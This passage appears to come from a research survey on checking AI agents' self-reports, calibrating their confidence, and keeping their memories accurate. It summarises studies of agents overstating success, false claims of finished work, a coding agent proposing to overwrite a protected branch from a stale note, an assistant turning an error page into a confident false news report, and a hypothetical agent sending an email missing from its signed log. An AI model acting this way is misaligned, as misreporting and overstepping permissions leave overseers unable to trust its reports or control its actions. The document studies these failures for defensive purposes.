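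These results weaken the case for sending every report to a person. They also weaken the claim that a model can't check work done by another copy of itself, since GPT-6 Astra found most of Codex's false claims in the robot tasks. They give less support to the first view, in which the agent labels its own run as it finishes, because the gains came from a separate check with its own instructions and, in the robot tests, a fresh context. A developer can add such a check cheaply, without building a signed record or hiring an auditor.

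A judge that reads only the record is still limited by what the record contains. In the run where the shop's reply was forged, the judge would find a submitted return, a reply reporting success and a report that matched both. It would have to open the order to catch the error.

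## Does comparing predictions with outcomes make an agent better?

Agents greatly overestimate how often they succeed. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models from late 2025 the same 100 programming tasks, then asked a second copy of each model how likely the finished code was to be correct. Gemini 3 Pro solved 22% of the tasks, but its copy's estimates averaged 77%. The figures were 35% and 73% for GPT-5.2-Codex, and 27% and 61% for Claude Opus 4.5.

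An agent that compared its estimates with the results could notice this gap and correct it, but only if it recorded its predictions before acting. In the three-server example, an agent with no recorded prediction could call the result a success because failures had halved, or a disappointment because they hadn't stopped, and give a plausible reason either way. If the agent had predicted "under 1.0%", the 1.9% result would show that the prediction was wrong, and so one of the agent's assumptions must have been wrong too.

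Seeing the finished work can also make an estimate worse. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before any work began, a copy of the model put the chance of success at 45%, because the agent might not have the exact name of an internal setting. After reading the finished code, another copy judged the logic sound and raised the estimate to 82%, but the code failed. For all three models, estimates made before the work separated successes from failures slightly better than estimates made afterwards, though the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

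### Scoring a prediction

Stated probabilities should be scored with a rule that rewards reporting one's true estimate. The usual choice is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. If *c* is the stated probability and *Y* is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the score is (*c* − *Y*)², and lower scores are better.

If the agent had been 90% confident in that prediction, it would score 0.9² = 0.81. At 60% confidence, it would score 0.6² = 0.36. If the prediction had come true, the scores would have been 0.01 and 0.16. Raising confidence from 60% to 90% therefore improves the score by 0.15 when the prediction is right, but worsens it by 0.45 when it is wrong.

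To see why honesty pays, suppose the event really has probability *p*. The expected score is

*p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*² = (*c* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The agent can't change the last term. The term before it is zero when *c* equals *p* and positive otherwise, so the agent does best by stating the true probability. If that is 60%, stating 60% gives an expected score of 0.24, while stating 90% gives 0.33.

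Other penalties can reward exaggeration. If the penalty were the distance between *c* and *Y*, the expected penalty at a true probability of 60% would be 0.6 − 0.2*c*. This is lowest at *c* = 1, so the agent would do best by claiming certainty.

An agent can get a good Brier score without being able to tell hard tasks from easy ones. On tasks with a 22% success rate, an agent that always said 77% would average 0.47, and an agent that always said 22% would average 0.17. The second agent is calibrated, meaning that events it gives a 22% chance happen 22% of the time, but it gives every task the same estimate. Researchers therefore also measure ranking, the chance that a random success received a higher estimate than a random failure. The estimates that Kaddour and colleagues collected before and after the work scored between 0.51 and 0.64, where guessing would score 0.5.

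Telling the copies to look for bugs before giving an estimate reduced overconfidence. But for GPT-5.2-Codex, the instruction lowered estimates by about the same amount on good and bad code, so it didn't help the model tell them apart. A statistical correction to the original estimates gave better calibration.

### Revising a claim after a miss

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CALIMEM*, describe an agent that uses its prediction errors to correct its memory. (They are a different group from the builders of the Self-Defining Operator.) The agent's job is to choose training data for another model. It writes a rule for selecting examples, trains the model on them, sees the score and tries another rule. Its memory holds the results so far and its claims about what they mean. Each round has four steps:

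1. Before training, the agent records the score it expects, the evidence and claims behind that number, and a result that would count against those claims.
2. After training, it calculates the residual, which is the observed score minus the predicted one.
3. It separately compares the new score with the best so far. This comparison decides whether it keeps the new rule or reverts to the old one.
4. It uses the residual to reconsider its claims, then rewrites them in the memory.

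In one task, the agent was choosing data for a model that identifies types of pancreas cell. Its best rule kept only examples with reliable labels and scored 0.860. The agent then tried rebalancing, which gives rare cell types a larger share of the data, and the score fell to 0.853. An agent with a memory but no predictions concluded that rebalancing doesn't help and never returned to the idea.

CaliMem's agent had predicted a gain of 0.01, so its residual was −0.017. Like the other agent, it reverted the change, but it recorded that rebalancing had failed in combination with the label filter, so it could still try rebalancing without the filter. The published example is partly reconstructed, because Li and colleagues adapted the second agent's run to the same move so that readers could compare the two runs.

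Keeping the two comparisons separate matters when a change succeeds for reasons the agent misjudged. Suppose the agent had predicted a score of 0.900 and got 0.865. It would keep the rule, because 0.865 is a new best, but would still have to revise the claim that led it to expect a much higher score.

CaliMem beat a basic agent with no such memory in 47 of 48 comparisons across biology and language-model training. To find out which part helped, Li and colleagues tested its parts separately with Claude Opus 4.8 on two kinds of biology task. The table shows the change from the basic agent, in points out of 100.

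| What the agent had | Predicting the effects of protein mutations | Combining cell data from different laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Memory only | +0.44 | +1.71 |
| Predictions only | −0.09 | +0.54 |
| Both | +0.98 | +3.36 |

Predictions gave almost no benefit on the protein tasks when the agent had no memory. Li and colleagues suggest that an agent without stored claims may notice a surprising result but keep the same assumptions. Adding predictions to a memory roughly doubled the memory's benefit in both cases.

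The gains are small. In the tasks on combining cell data, the basic agent's instructions fixed which genes the model used, while CaliMem's let the agent change them, which may account for some of the 3.36-point gain. The protein tasks had no such difference, so the gain of about one point there is cleaner evidence. Each score also came from a single training run, so a residual as small as −0.017 could partly reflect chance, and an agent that tries to explain every miss of that size will sometimes be explaining noise.

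CaliMem lets the agent decide what a wrong prediction means. StepLearn leaves less to the agent's judgement. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested it on websites and simulated household tasks in *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later*. After an informative step, a small model writes a rule and lists the observable effects that would support or contradict it. The agent can use the rule for the rest of that attempt, but the rule must make correct predictions in attempts that weren't used to create it before it carries over to later tasks.

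The agent can't see a rule while it is being tested. When the agent chooses an action the rule applies to, the harness fixes the rule's prediction, runs the action and uses a program to compare the prediction with the outcome. Each later attempt counts at most once for or against a rule, so ten similar steps in one attempt don't count as ten confirmations.

With GPT-5-mini, StepLearn completed 59.9% of the web tasks and 84.0% of the household tasks, compared with 55.6% and 71.3% for the best rival method. The component tests that Zhao and colleagues highlight suggest that it helps to learn at every step, use a rule immediately and keep the memory. They are weaker evidence that the prediction trials raised the scores.

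An agent can also use predictions without learning a general lesson from them. *PreAct* (2026) describes an agent that replays stored steps on familiar computer tasks. Each step comes with a prediction of what the screen should show afterwards. As long as the screen matches, the agent continues without calling the language model. If the screen differs, the agent goes back to slower reasoning and adds the new case to its stored plan.

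### Training an agent to expect its own failures

A developer can also use outcomes to train the agent's confidence. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, to state with every action the probability that the whole attempt would succeed. The agent made six attempts at each task. After each attempt, every step was labelled with the final result and earned a reward of 1 − (*c* − *Y*)², where *c* is the stated confidence and *Y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure. This reward is one minus the Brier score. The training also rewarded success and correctly formatted answers, and a small additional term affected how widely the confidence varied.

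In ALFWorld, the text-based household simulation, the agent's average confidence fell from 47.5% to between 8% and 16%, depending on the version of the reward. That was much closer to the actual share of steps that belonged to successful attempts, which was only 5.7% because failed attempts went on for longer. The Brier score improved from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054.

Most of that improvement came from the agent learning how rarely it succeeds, as Hathidara acknowledges. An agent that predicted a 5.7% chance of success at every step would score 0.054 with no other information. The first three steps of each attempt are more informative, because the agent can't yet tell from them how long the attempt will run. Of the 10% of those steps where the agent was most confident, the share from successful attempts rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

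The agent did not get better at the tasks themselves. It succeeded in 20.1% of attempts before training and between 18.9% and 20.3% afterwards. In TextWorld, a set of text games, success rose from 14.6% to 26.2%, but the training rewarded success as well as accurate confidence.

The agent mainly learned which tasks it tends to fail. After training, its confidence at the first step, before any feedback from the simulation, was higher for a successful attempt than for a failed one 64% to 70% of the time, up from 56%. When Hathidara compared only attempts at the same task, the ALFWorld agent was no better than before training at telling which would succeed. The TextWorld agent improved at this over the first few steps, but the advantage disappeared over the full attempt.

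The training method probably explains part of this. If all six attempts at a task fail, every step lowers the agent's confidence in that task, and the agent has no example of a better attempt to learn from. An agent trained this way could hand a task to a person at the start because it usually fails at that kind of task. In the three-server example, it might learn that restarting several servers at once often goes wrong but still not know that this restart had missed server C.

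### An outcome does not name its cause

A correct prediction and a verified result don't establish why the result happened. For example, an agent might credit a note whenever it succeeds at a task where the harness supplied that note. *Delivered, Not Used* (Xu, Li and Xu, 2026) shows how often this would credit the wrong thing.

Researchers ran GPT-6 Luna on 500 programming tasks with three memory systems in four configurations. They ran each configuration on the full set of tasks four times, and did the same with an agent that had no memory. The agents with memories solved 72.7% to 73.4% of the tasks on average, and the agent without one solved 73.0%. Another model then read the records and traced each note from when the agent received it to any action it influenced.

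In 71 runs, an agent with a memory solved a task that the agent without one had failed all four times. The judge found a helpful use of a note in 6 of them. In 87 runs, an agent with a memory failed a task that the agent without one had always solved, and the judge traced harm to a note in one. Chance can explain most of these reversals, since any two runs without a memory also differed, with each solving about 18 tasks that the other failed.

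The final result can also be a poor guide to whether a note helped. Of the 383 runs in which a note helped, 89 still failed. In another run, a note about a different bug led the agent to the wrong part of a program. A test ruled that part out, the agent found the real fault, and the run counted as a success. An agent that learned only from the result would have given the misleading note more weight.

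These findings depend on a model's reading of each record, and a note can influence an agent without leaving a trace. A firmer test is to withhold notes at random. If the harness always or never supplies a note, its log lacks the comparable tasks needed to measure the note's effect. *Causal Memory Policy* (2026) reports this problem for half the notes needed in LongMemEval, a memory test for chat assistants. It proposes supplying each note with a known probability, so that developers can compare results with and without it. Some tasks will then lack a note that would have helped.

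Knowing the outcome sometimes helps an agent little, even when it studies each attempt closely. In *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (Yao, Zou and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra controlled simulated robot arms and rewrote its notes after every attempt. On eight tasks, it made one series of 20 attempts in which it learned the official result each time, and another in which it had to judge the result from the camera images and its own record.

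| Task | Success without official results | Success with official results |
|---|---|---|
| Inserting a peg | 90% | 65% |
| Tightening a nut | 60% | 30% |
| Loading a dishwasher | 95% | 90% |
| Placing dishes | 100% | 100% |
| Collecting coffee beans | 35% | 50% |
| Sorting out fruit | 70% | 95% |
| Installing a gear | 25% | 65% |
| Placing utensils | 45% | 95% |
| Average | 65.0% | 73.8% |

Giving the agent official results helped on four tasks, made no difference on one and coincided with lower success on three. Each condition had only one series, so the lower figures are more likely due to chance than to any harm from the results. Even without being told whether it had succeeded, the agent learned a good deal, probably because the images often showed what had gone wrong. Telling an agent only whether it succeeded helps most when it can't see the result for itself.

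An agent can draw a doubtful lesson from a true outcome, as the pen-placement task shows. In four of its seven training successes, the agent was making a late adjustment to a pen that already seemed to be standing in its holder when the official success was recorded. The agent noted that such an adjustment "can precede success without proving its exact mechanism", but still recommended late adjustments. With those notes, it succeeded in 5 of 20 test attempts. Yao and colleagues list checking each rewrite before it enters the memory as future work.

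### Results that arrive late

It is harder to tell which change caused a result when the result takes days to appear. A longer timeout might seem harmless until heavy traffic at the end of the month ties up the database. By then the agent may have made twenty other changes. *Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026) describes a system that learns when to add to or tidy its notes, but it credits each action only with the result of the current task, so storing a note gets no credit if the note becomes useful three tasks later.

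The simplest remedy is to give each action an identifier and require later reports to quote it. *Feedback-Normalized Developer Memory for Reinforcement-Learning Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system in which a developer may report days later how a problem was solved. If the report identifies the earlier memory search, the system links the two with a confidence of 1. Otherwise, it looks for a recent search from a compatible session and project and links the report to that with a confidence of 0.75. The designers chose these numbers, and they warn that late feedback can still be attached to the wrong event.

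An identifier connects a report to an action, but it doesn't prove that the action caused what the report describes. Each prediction should also include a time for measuring the result, and the agent should treat the result as undecided until then. StepLearn does this by not counting missing feedback for or against a rule. A result at the end of the attempt can then settle a pending prediction.

### What would have happened anyway

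In the three-server example, server C kept the old setting by accident, so it gave a rough idea of what would have happened without the change. An operator can set up this comparison deliberately by withholding the change from a control group of comparable servers or requests.

Suppose a larger service handles 100,000 requests in a day, and 4.0% of them normally fail. The operator sends 10,000 requests, chosen at random, to servers with a longer timeout and the other 90,000 to servers with the old timeout.

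| Group | Failures before | Failures during the trial | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer timeout (10,000 requests) | 4.0% | 2.5% | −1.5 points |
| Old timeout (90,000 requests) | 4.0% | 3.0% | −1.0 point |
| Difference due to the timeout | | | −0.5 points |

The timeout accounts for only a third of the improvement on the changed servers. The drop there was 1.5 points, but there was also a 1-point drop on the servers the agent hadn't touched. An agent that looked only at the changed servers would credit the timeout with all 1.5 points.

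The trial also has to be large enough to distinguish a real improvement from chance. Over 10,000 requests, the longer timeout produced 250 failures where the old one would have produced about 300, a gap that would rarely occur by chance. If the trial had covered only 1,000 requests, the figures would have been 25 and 30, which are too close to rule out chance.

The example also shows that an agent can score well on a prediction without learning whether the change helped. If the agent had predicted with 90% confidence that failures on the changed servers would fall to 3.0% or less, its Brier score would have been an excellent 0.01. But the rate on the unchanged servers also fell to 3.0%. A prediction about the difference between the two groups, such as "at least one point lower than with the old timeout", would have been wrong and would have taught the agent more.

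Software companies often run such trials as staged rollouts, or canary releases, in which a change first reaches a small share of users. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) suggests sending about 10% of live traffic to the new version and the rest to the unchanged one. If results hold up over a set period, the new version replaces the old one. If they get worse, the system automatically restores the old version. A staged rollout limits the damage from a bad change, but it measures the change's effect only if the two groups are comparable and the operator watches both over the same period.

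*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) applies the same procedure to changes that an agent proposes to make to itself. The developer freezes the proposed version, sets the pass criteria in advance and names someone with the authority to stop the trial. If the agent adapts during the trial, the result normally counts as a new version that needs its own test. Splitting live traffic between versions may be enough to test an agent that only summarises documents, but an agent that changes records may need to run without real effects or with a person approving each action.

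Whoever runs the trial can still bias it, for example by checking the results every hour and stopping at the first good one. *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026) guards against one form of bias by locking the agent's candidate programs before each batch's outcomes arrive. Any program supported by those outcomes takes effect only in the next batch.

Meta's experience suggests that agents need such limits. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that helps staff run controlled trials of product changes. The agent's tendency to be helpful threatened the statistical validity of the results. Meta left the calculations to fixed statistical software and the launch decisions to people.

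Some actions allow no control group, such as a change to a database that all the servers share. Even the timeout trial could give a misleading result if the servers with the longer timeout occupied the database for longer and slowed the others. The old setting would then look worse than it was, and the agent would record a benefit that disappears once every server has the longer timeout.

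## What unverified results do to an agent's memory over time

If an agent wrongly records that the longer timeout helped, it will read that note the next time the servers slow down. Supporters of everyday feedback expect good notes to outnumber such errors as experience builds up, while supporters of an admission gate expect the errors to multiply because the agent reads its old notes before writing new ones. Experiments published since August 2026 show that both can happen, depending on how the memory starts, the model's prior knowledge and how the harness picks notes.

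### The arithmetic of the loop

Suppose a store holds 100 notes, 40 of them false. The agent reads a few, does a task and adds one note. A false note raises the false share to 41/101, or 40.6%, and a true one lowers it to 40/101, or 39.6%.

Now suppose that each new note has a 60% chance of being false. On average, the false share rises to 40.2% after one note, 40.4% after two and 40.6% after three. With a 20% chance, it falls to 39.8%, 39.6% and 39.4%. In general, if *f* is the false share, *n* the number of notes and *g* the chance that the next note is false, the average change is

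(*g* − *f*) / (*n* + 1).

The false share therefore rises whenever *g* is greater than *f*, and each note matters less as the store grows.

If *g* stayed at 60%, the false share would climb towards 60% and level off. But an agent that reads more false notes is more likely to write one, so *g* usually rises with *f*. Suppose an agent reads three notes at random and repeats what most of them state. If 40 notes in 100 are false, it reads at least two false ones, and so writes a false one, about 35% of the time. That is less than 40%, so the false share falls. If 60 are false, the chance is about 65%, so the share rises.

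| Notes in the store | False share, starting from 40% | False share, starting from 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40% | 60% |
| 200 | 36% | 64% |
| 1,000 | 23% | 77% |
| 10,000 | 5% | 95% |

These paths are averages. This agent's errors disappear if fewer than half of its notes are false and multiply if more than half are. An agent that already knows some of the facts, or can look them up, could recover from a worse start.

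### Runs that end mostly true or mostly false

In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran this loop with language models. Each run used one invented fact, such as the revenue of a made-up company, so no model could know the answer from its training. The store began with ten notes, nine of which gave the figure with one digit wrong. At each of 150 steps, the harness picked eight notes at random, the agent answered a plain question about the figure, and the harness stored the answer as a new note. The harness never deleted any notes.

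In 220 runs with five open models, 173 memory stores ended with more than half their notes false, 39 ended with less than a third false, and 8 fell in between. The average final share of false notes was 79%, but only 18 runs ended within ten points of it, so a developer who tracked only the average would misrepresent most of the runs.

The runs split because small differences in the notes a model read greatly changed what it wrote. When six of the eight notes were false, Gemma 3 27B gave the false figure 10% of the time. With seven false notes it did so 93% of the time, and with eight it always did. Chen and colleagues also simulated an agent that ignored its notes and gave the false figure at a fixed rate of 30%, and more than a third of its runs ended between the two extremes.

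In two of its runs, each about a different invented fact, Gemma began by reading seven false notes and one true one. In one run it then wrote the true figure, and after 150 steps 7% of the notes were false. In the other it wrote the false figure, and 99% were false by the end.

In 12 of the first 15 runs, the change in the false share after two steps already pointed to the final outcome. Chen and colleagues have no explanation for this early split. They first attributed it to each note counting for more in a small store, but ruled that out after calculating that a run could still have moved from one extreme to the other at any time in the first 49 steps. The formula for the average change doesn't predict the final outcomes either. By their calculation, the false share should have fallen on average at the start for four of the five models, yet most of those models' runs ended mostly false.

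Errors did much less damage when the models knew something about the subject. Chen and colleagues repeated the test with 36 real capital cities and two of the five models, again starting with nine of every ten notes false. About 17% of those runs ended mostly false, compared with 76% of the same two models' runs on invented facts. When all eight notes gave the wrong city, the models repeated it 71% of the time for the capitals they knew least and 41% for those they knew best.

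An operations agent is usually closer to the invented case. No model learns from training whether server C still has the old timeout, so the agent has little reason to doubt a note about it. Two larger models, both now old, were also vulnerable to invented facts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended mostly false in all 20 runs, and GPT-4o did in 14 of 20.

### Early checks, gates and labels

Someone who can check only some of an agent's notes has to decide when to check them. Chen and colleagues added 15 correct notes to each 150-step run and varied only the timing.

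| When the correct notes arrived | Runs that ended mostly false |
|---|---|
| At the start | 20% |
| Spread evenly | 33% |
| At the end | 40% |
| Never | 47% |

Each row covers only 15 runs, and the last figure was probably lucky, since 79% of the 220 runs without correct notes ended mostly false. The schedules ranked the same in a larger test with 45 correct notes and 220 runs per schedule. The final false share averaged 59% of the highest possible level when the correct notes came first, 67% when they were spread out and 77% when they came last.

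A correct note lowers the share of false notes more in a small memory than in a large one. Adding one to a store of ten notes, nine of them false, lowers the share from 90% to 82%. Adding one to a store of 100 notes, 90 of them false, lowers it only to 89%. A company that can run only a few checks should therefore run most of them while an agent's memory is new.

Checking new notes against old ones can make things worse. Chen and colleagues tested a gate that admitted an answer only if it agreed with the majority of the notes the agent had just read. The gate helped or did no harm when the store started mostly true, but when the store started mostly false, it rejected correct answers and admitted false ones. For three of the models, the average share of false notes ended at 73%, 75% and 93% without the gate, and above 99% for all three with it. This was the simplest possible gate, and the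 result doesn't carry over to one that compares each note with the evidence from the run, as EDV's reviewers do.

Labelling each note with its source did not reliably help. It reduced the number of runs that ended with mostly false notes in only two of the five models, and it made some models more likely to copy false notes. When Chen and colleagues made the labels match the truth, every model ended with fewer false notes than when they scrambled the labels, and reversed labels produced the most false notes. Between these extremes, however, the number of false notes did not change steadily with the accuracy of the labels. A label such as "written by the agent" identifies who made a claim, but in this loop the agent was about as likely to be wrong as the notes it had read.

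These percentages depend on the harness picking notes at random. Many memory systems, including ReasoningBank, instead retrieve the notes most similar to the current task. When Chen and colleagues switched to a similarity search, the share of runs that ended with mostly false notes fell from 53% to 3% for stores that began with one false note in ten. For stores that began with nine in ten, it rose from about 90% to 100%.

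The search kept returning the same notes. In one check, it returned the same eight at 59 consecutive steps, while random selection never repeated a set. A fixed selection seems to push a store further in the direction it started, but Chen and colleagues tested two more precise explanations and could support neither. The comparison covered two models. Before relying on any of these rates, a developer would have to measure the effect with their own search method and with a store that allows notes to be deleted.

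### Lessons that shape their own evidence

The notes in that experiment were answers to a single question. A lesson such as "restart the servers and go by the success message" also changes the agent's actions, and therefore the records it later learns from.

In the three-server example, an agent with that lesson stops checking whether each server restarted. The records of its next ten runs then show ten restarts, ten success messages and no failures, because the agent didn't check for any. A model that reads those records will probably write the same lesson again, even if someone has deleted the original. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) calls this error reproduction.

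One remedy, Anti-Persistence, keeps the record of each run and its result but doesn't store lessons drawn from them. When a new task arrives, the harness finds records of similar tasks. It can show them to the agent unchanged or have a model turn them into one of three kinds of advice: patterns to imitate, an overall strategy, or mistakes to avoid. It chooses among these four options mainly by how well each has worked on similar tasks, and discards any advice after the task. Jit-Mem also writes advice only when a task needs it.

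Wang and colleagues compared kinds of memory over ten rounds of practice, using simulated household tasks, online shopping and school science experiments with three open models. The results on tasks set aside for testing, averaged over the nine combinations of model and benchmark, were:

| What the agent kept | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 41% |
| Records of past runs | 53.5% |
| Lessons | 49.0% |
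| Records and lessons | 49.3% |
| Records, with temporary advice | 59.9% |

The paper's title overstates the case, because agents that kept lessons still did better on average than agents that kept nothing. But adding lessons to the records lowered success in most settings, and in one it left the agent worse off than with no memory. In that setting, Llama 4 Scout on the science tasks, the success rate was 9.4% without a memory, 20.0% with records, and 7.2% with records and lessons.

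The most direct test of the remedy used the same kind of temporary advice but varied whether the harness stored it afterwards.

| Model and tasks | Advice discarded | Advice stored |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, household | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout, shopping | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Discarding the advice helped every time, though much less with Qwen on the household tasks. The reason is less certain. Stored advice might repeat old errors, crowd out better material or fit the next task badly.

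Wang and colleagues looked for signs that errors in memory carry over into new lessons. They flagged lessons that were associated with lower success when the agent used them. In most settings, lessons drawn from runs that had used a flagged lesson were more likely to be flagged themselves. Task difficulty could produce the same pattern, because the agent could retrieve certain lessons mainly on harder tasks and also fail those tasks more often. The published figures don't include the number of lessons in each group.

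Deleting poor lessons did not help much in these tests. AutoRefine, a rival system that removes its lowest-scoring lessons every second round, beat plain lesson storage in only one of six settings and did worse in four. It also differs in how it searches for and writes lessons, so the deletions may not explain these results. Still, deleting a lesson doesn't remove later lessons based on it or change the records of runs it influenced.

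Anti-Persistence has the same weakness in a milder form. Temporary advice still affects what the agent does, and the harness keeps the record of that run. The agent also loses any lesson that was reliably right. In a separate test on 30 tasks in simulated apps, an agent completed 23% with no stored skills, 40% with correct ones and 20% with incorrect ones. A memory with a reliable way to separate correct skills from incorrect ones would therefore be worth keeping.

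### What one wrong note can do

A single wrong note can cause harm even if it produces no further notes. *StateWise* (Peng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) looked for such cases in 100 real sessions between developers and coding agents, and found 40 in which an agent seemed to keep acting on old information after evidence appeared that it no longer applied. The consequences included failed tasks, user corrections and unsafe changes. The paper calls these candidate cases because a session record can't prove that the old information caused the failure.

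In one example, a coding agent has a note in memory that a project's main branch is unprotected. The project has since forbidden overwriting that branch, but the agent trusts its note and proposes to overwrite the branch. A safety filter could block the command, but the note would remain, and the agent could propose the same thing in its next task.

Before an action runs, StateWise looks for the note behind it. It removes or changes one note at a time, keeps everything else the same, and asks the agent to plan again. If the proposed action changes, the note is "decision-critical". StateWise then checks whether the note is still true by reading the current settings or by asking the developer about things only they can know, such as their intent. It saves the correction for later tasks, and the agent plans again. In the example, the agent opens a request for colleagues to review its changes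 instead.

On 150 coding tasks with wrong information in memory, an agent with StateWise acted correctly in 93.3% and took no unsafe actions. The ordinary agent acted correctly in 38.7%. Peng and colleagues built both StateWise and the test.

The agent needs the correct fact about the branch in place of the wrong note. Deleting the note might not have been enough, because the agent would still have had no record that the branch was protected and might have tried to overwrite it.

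In *MemDoctor*, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a missing or altered fact is put back. Their agent answered questions about long conversations that included photographs. They introduced errors, such as omitting a fact, changing it or misdescribing a photograph, and traced each error to the final answer. For comparison, they repeated every run with an edit that only reordered the sentences.

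An answer became wrong in 267 cases, and restoring the one fact corrected 209 of them. Of the rest, 55 were due to chance or also went wrong after the harmless edit, and 3 stayed wrong. The errors did the most damage when no other note contained the same fact, so a second, independent note gives some protection. These results are more encouraging than those of Wang and colleagues, probably because the agent only answered questions. It did not act on its notes and then learn from the results, so one error had fewer ways to spread.

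An agent's wrong answer rarely shows where the error began. Jiang and colleagues traced 394 ordinary failures of a small model to their source and found that 62% began while the model was storing, updating or retrieving notes, before it started to answer. In one case, the agent had labelled a photograph of a wallflower as frangipani. When later asked for photographs of frangipani, it returned that one and cited its own note as evidence.

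People outside the company can also plant false notes in an agent's memory on purpose.

### Notes that used to be true

An agent has to recheck notes that can go out of date, such as a customer's address, before it acts on them, but it can't check everything it has stored.

*When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) studies which notes agents choose to check. In the main scenario, an agent inherits six one-line notes about a business and may look up the original records behind two of them. One note warns that a targeted discount made customers leave and must not be used again. A later record withdraws that warning, but nobody has updated the note. A competitor then cuts its prices, which makes the discount tempting.

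If the agent had looked up the record behind the note, it would also have seen the withdrawal. Across six current models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, agents looked it up only 20% of the time. The rate was 67% when Nakayashiki replaced the warning in the note with a neutral statement. The agents seem to have taken a firm prohibition as settled and not in need of checking.

In 116 of 150 runs with the outdated warning, the agent followed it. In the 32 runs where the agent chose to look up the warning, it saw the newer record and followed that every time. In the other 118, its decision matched the newer record only twice.

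Nakayashiki then used one of the two checks to look up the warning, regardless of what the agent had asked for. The number of decisions that matched the current record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. The agent still received only two records, so the improvement came from the choice of records. Ten other models showed the same pattern.

Nakayashiki knew in advance which note was out of date, which a working agent would not know. In a related test with six notes, three of which contained restrictions, simply telling the agents to give priority to notes that limited an action they were considering worked nearly as well. Their decisions matched the current record 89 percentage points more often with this instruction than without it. Showing the date of the latest source record next to each note did not clearly change which notes they checked. Allowing more checks also helped, as the agents looked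 up the outdated restriction 17% of the time with two checks and 89% with four.

The instruction worked in a scenario where the outdated note restricted the action the agent had a reason to take. An agent given the same instruction might still miss an outdated note that encourages an action, such as "the longer timeout is safe at month end". All the scenarios were artificial, and they don't show how often working agents hold outdated notes.

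### An error page that became news

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes such failures in the daily use of a personal assistant that Wu runs. The assistant is built from language models, with about 40 scheduled jobs and a store of more than 1,000 notes, and it messages daily summaries to its owner. Over eight weeks in spring 2026, it had 22 incidents in which something failed while every automatic check showed no problem. These incidents went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days.

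In one of them, a request to a website failed and returned an error page. A logging fault saved the page's text in a file where another job expected to find news. The model that read the file wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" instead of reporting an error. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had had no such crisis, but the system sent the analysis to the owner in the usual digest.

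The error message was in the system the whole time, but it looked like ordinary news by the time it reached a person. An agent that later learned from the digest would have found a clear, well-written account, with no sign that it came from a failed request. Wu documents four incidents in which a model turned faulty input into a confident false report. In other incidents of this kind, old alerts had stayed in the chat history, or the harness had passed on summaries from earlier days without marking where they came from.

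A person reading the assistant's output caught about 70% of the failures. The system's 4,286 automated tests caught almost none, partly because they relied on the same assumptions that had caused some of the faults. Wu also reviewed 15 incidents against a separate set of system-wide checks. The checks had prevented none of the incidents beforehand, but after Wu added the lessons from each one, they would have blocked 87% from happening again.

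These figures come from a single system. Wu classified the incidents with Claude, which had helped build the system, and nobody independent repeated the classification. The study includes only failures that the automatic checks missed at first, so the 70% doesn't mean that people catch most of an agent's failures. The count also excludes any failure that nobody had noticed by June.

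## Does a signed record have to be true?

If Wu's assistant had signed each digest before sending it, the signature on the report of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" would have been valid even though the crisis was fictional.

A record can be unchanged, complete or true, and it can have one of these properties without the others.

| Property | How it could fail in the three-server example | What could reveal the failure |
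|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Someone moves B's restart from 14:07 to 13:57 | The signature, or a hash held elsewhere |
| Complete | The log has no entry for C's failed restart | Another party's account of the same events |
| True | The log states that C restarted | A look at server C |

The writer's own signature helps to show that a record is unchanged. It can't show that the record is complete or true.

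### The email missing from a valid log

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an invented company that says a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent's signed and hash-chained log for March passes every check and lists three external emails with attachments. But the company's mail gateway, which all outgoing email must pass through, recorded four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that isn't logged, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account.

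Without the gateway, nobody would have known there was anything to explain. Zhao proves that reading the log more closely couldn't have helped. Suppose the log lists emails *a* and *b*, both approved. In one possible history, the agent sent only those two. In another, it also sent *c*, which nobody had approved, and left it out of the log. The log is identical in both histories, including its signatures and hashes, so anyone who reads only the log must give the same answer in both when asked whether every email was approved. Either yes or no would be wrong in one of the histories, so the only safe answer is that the log can't settle the question. Depositing a hash outside the company makes no difference, because the agent would deposit the hash of a log without *c*.

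The company's statement that its agent sent no unapproved emails is easier to disprove than to support. One email from the agent that has no match in a complete list of approvals disproves it. To support it, an auditor needs a record that would have shown any unapproved email, and the agent's own log isn't such a record.

Other work on signed records depends on the same condition. *ClaimReceipt* (2026), a paper on evaluating agents, concludes that a checker needs a set of records fixed in advance to detect missing ones. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) proves strong guarantees for its signed traces, but assumes that the trace is complete and the recorder is honest.

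### Valid hash chains on false records

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines what working harnesses record. Its title refers to the courtroom rule that a party's own account of its conduct does not prove what it did.

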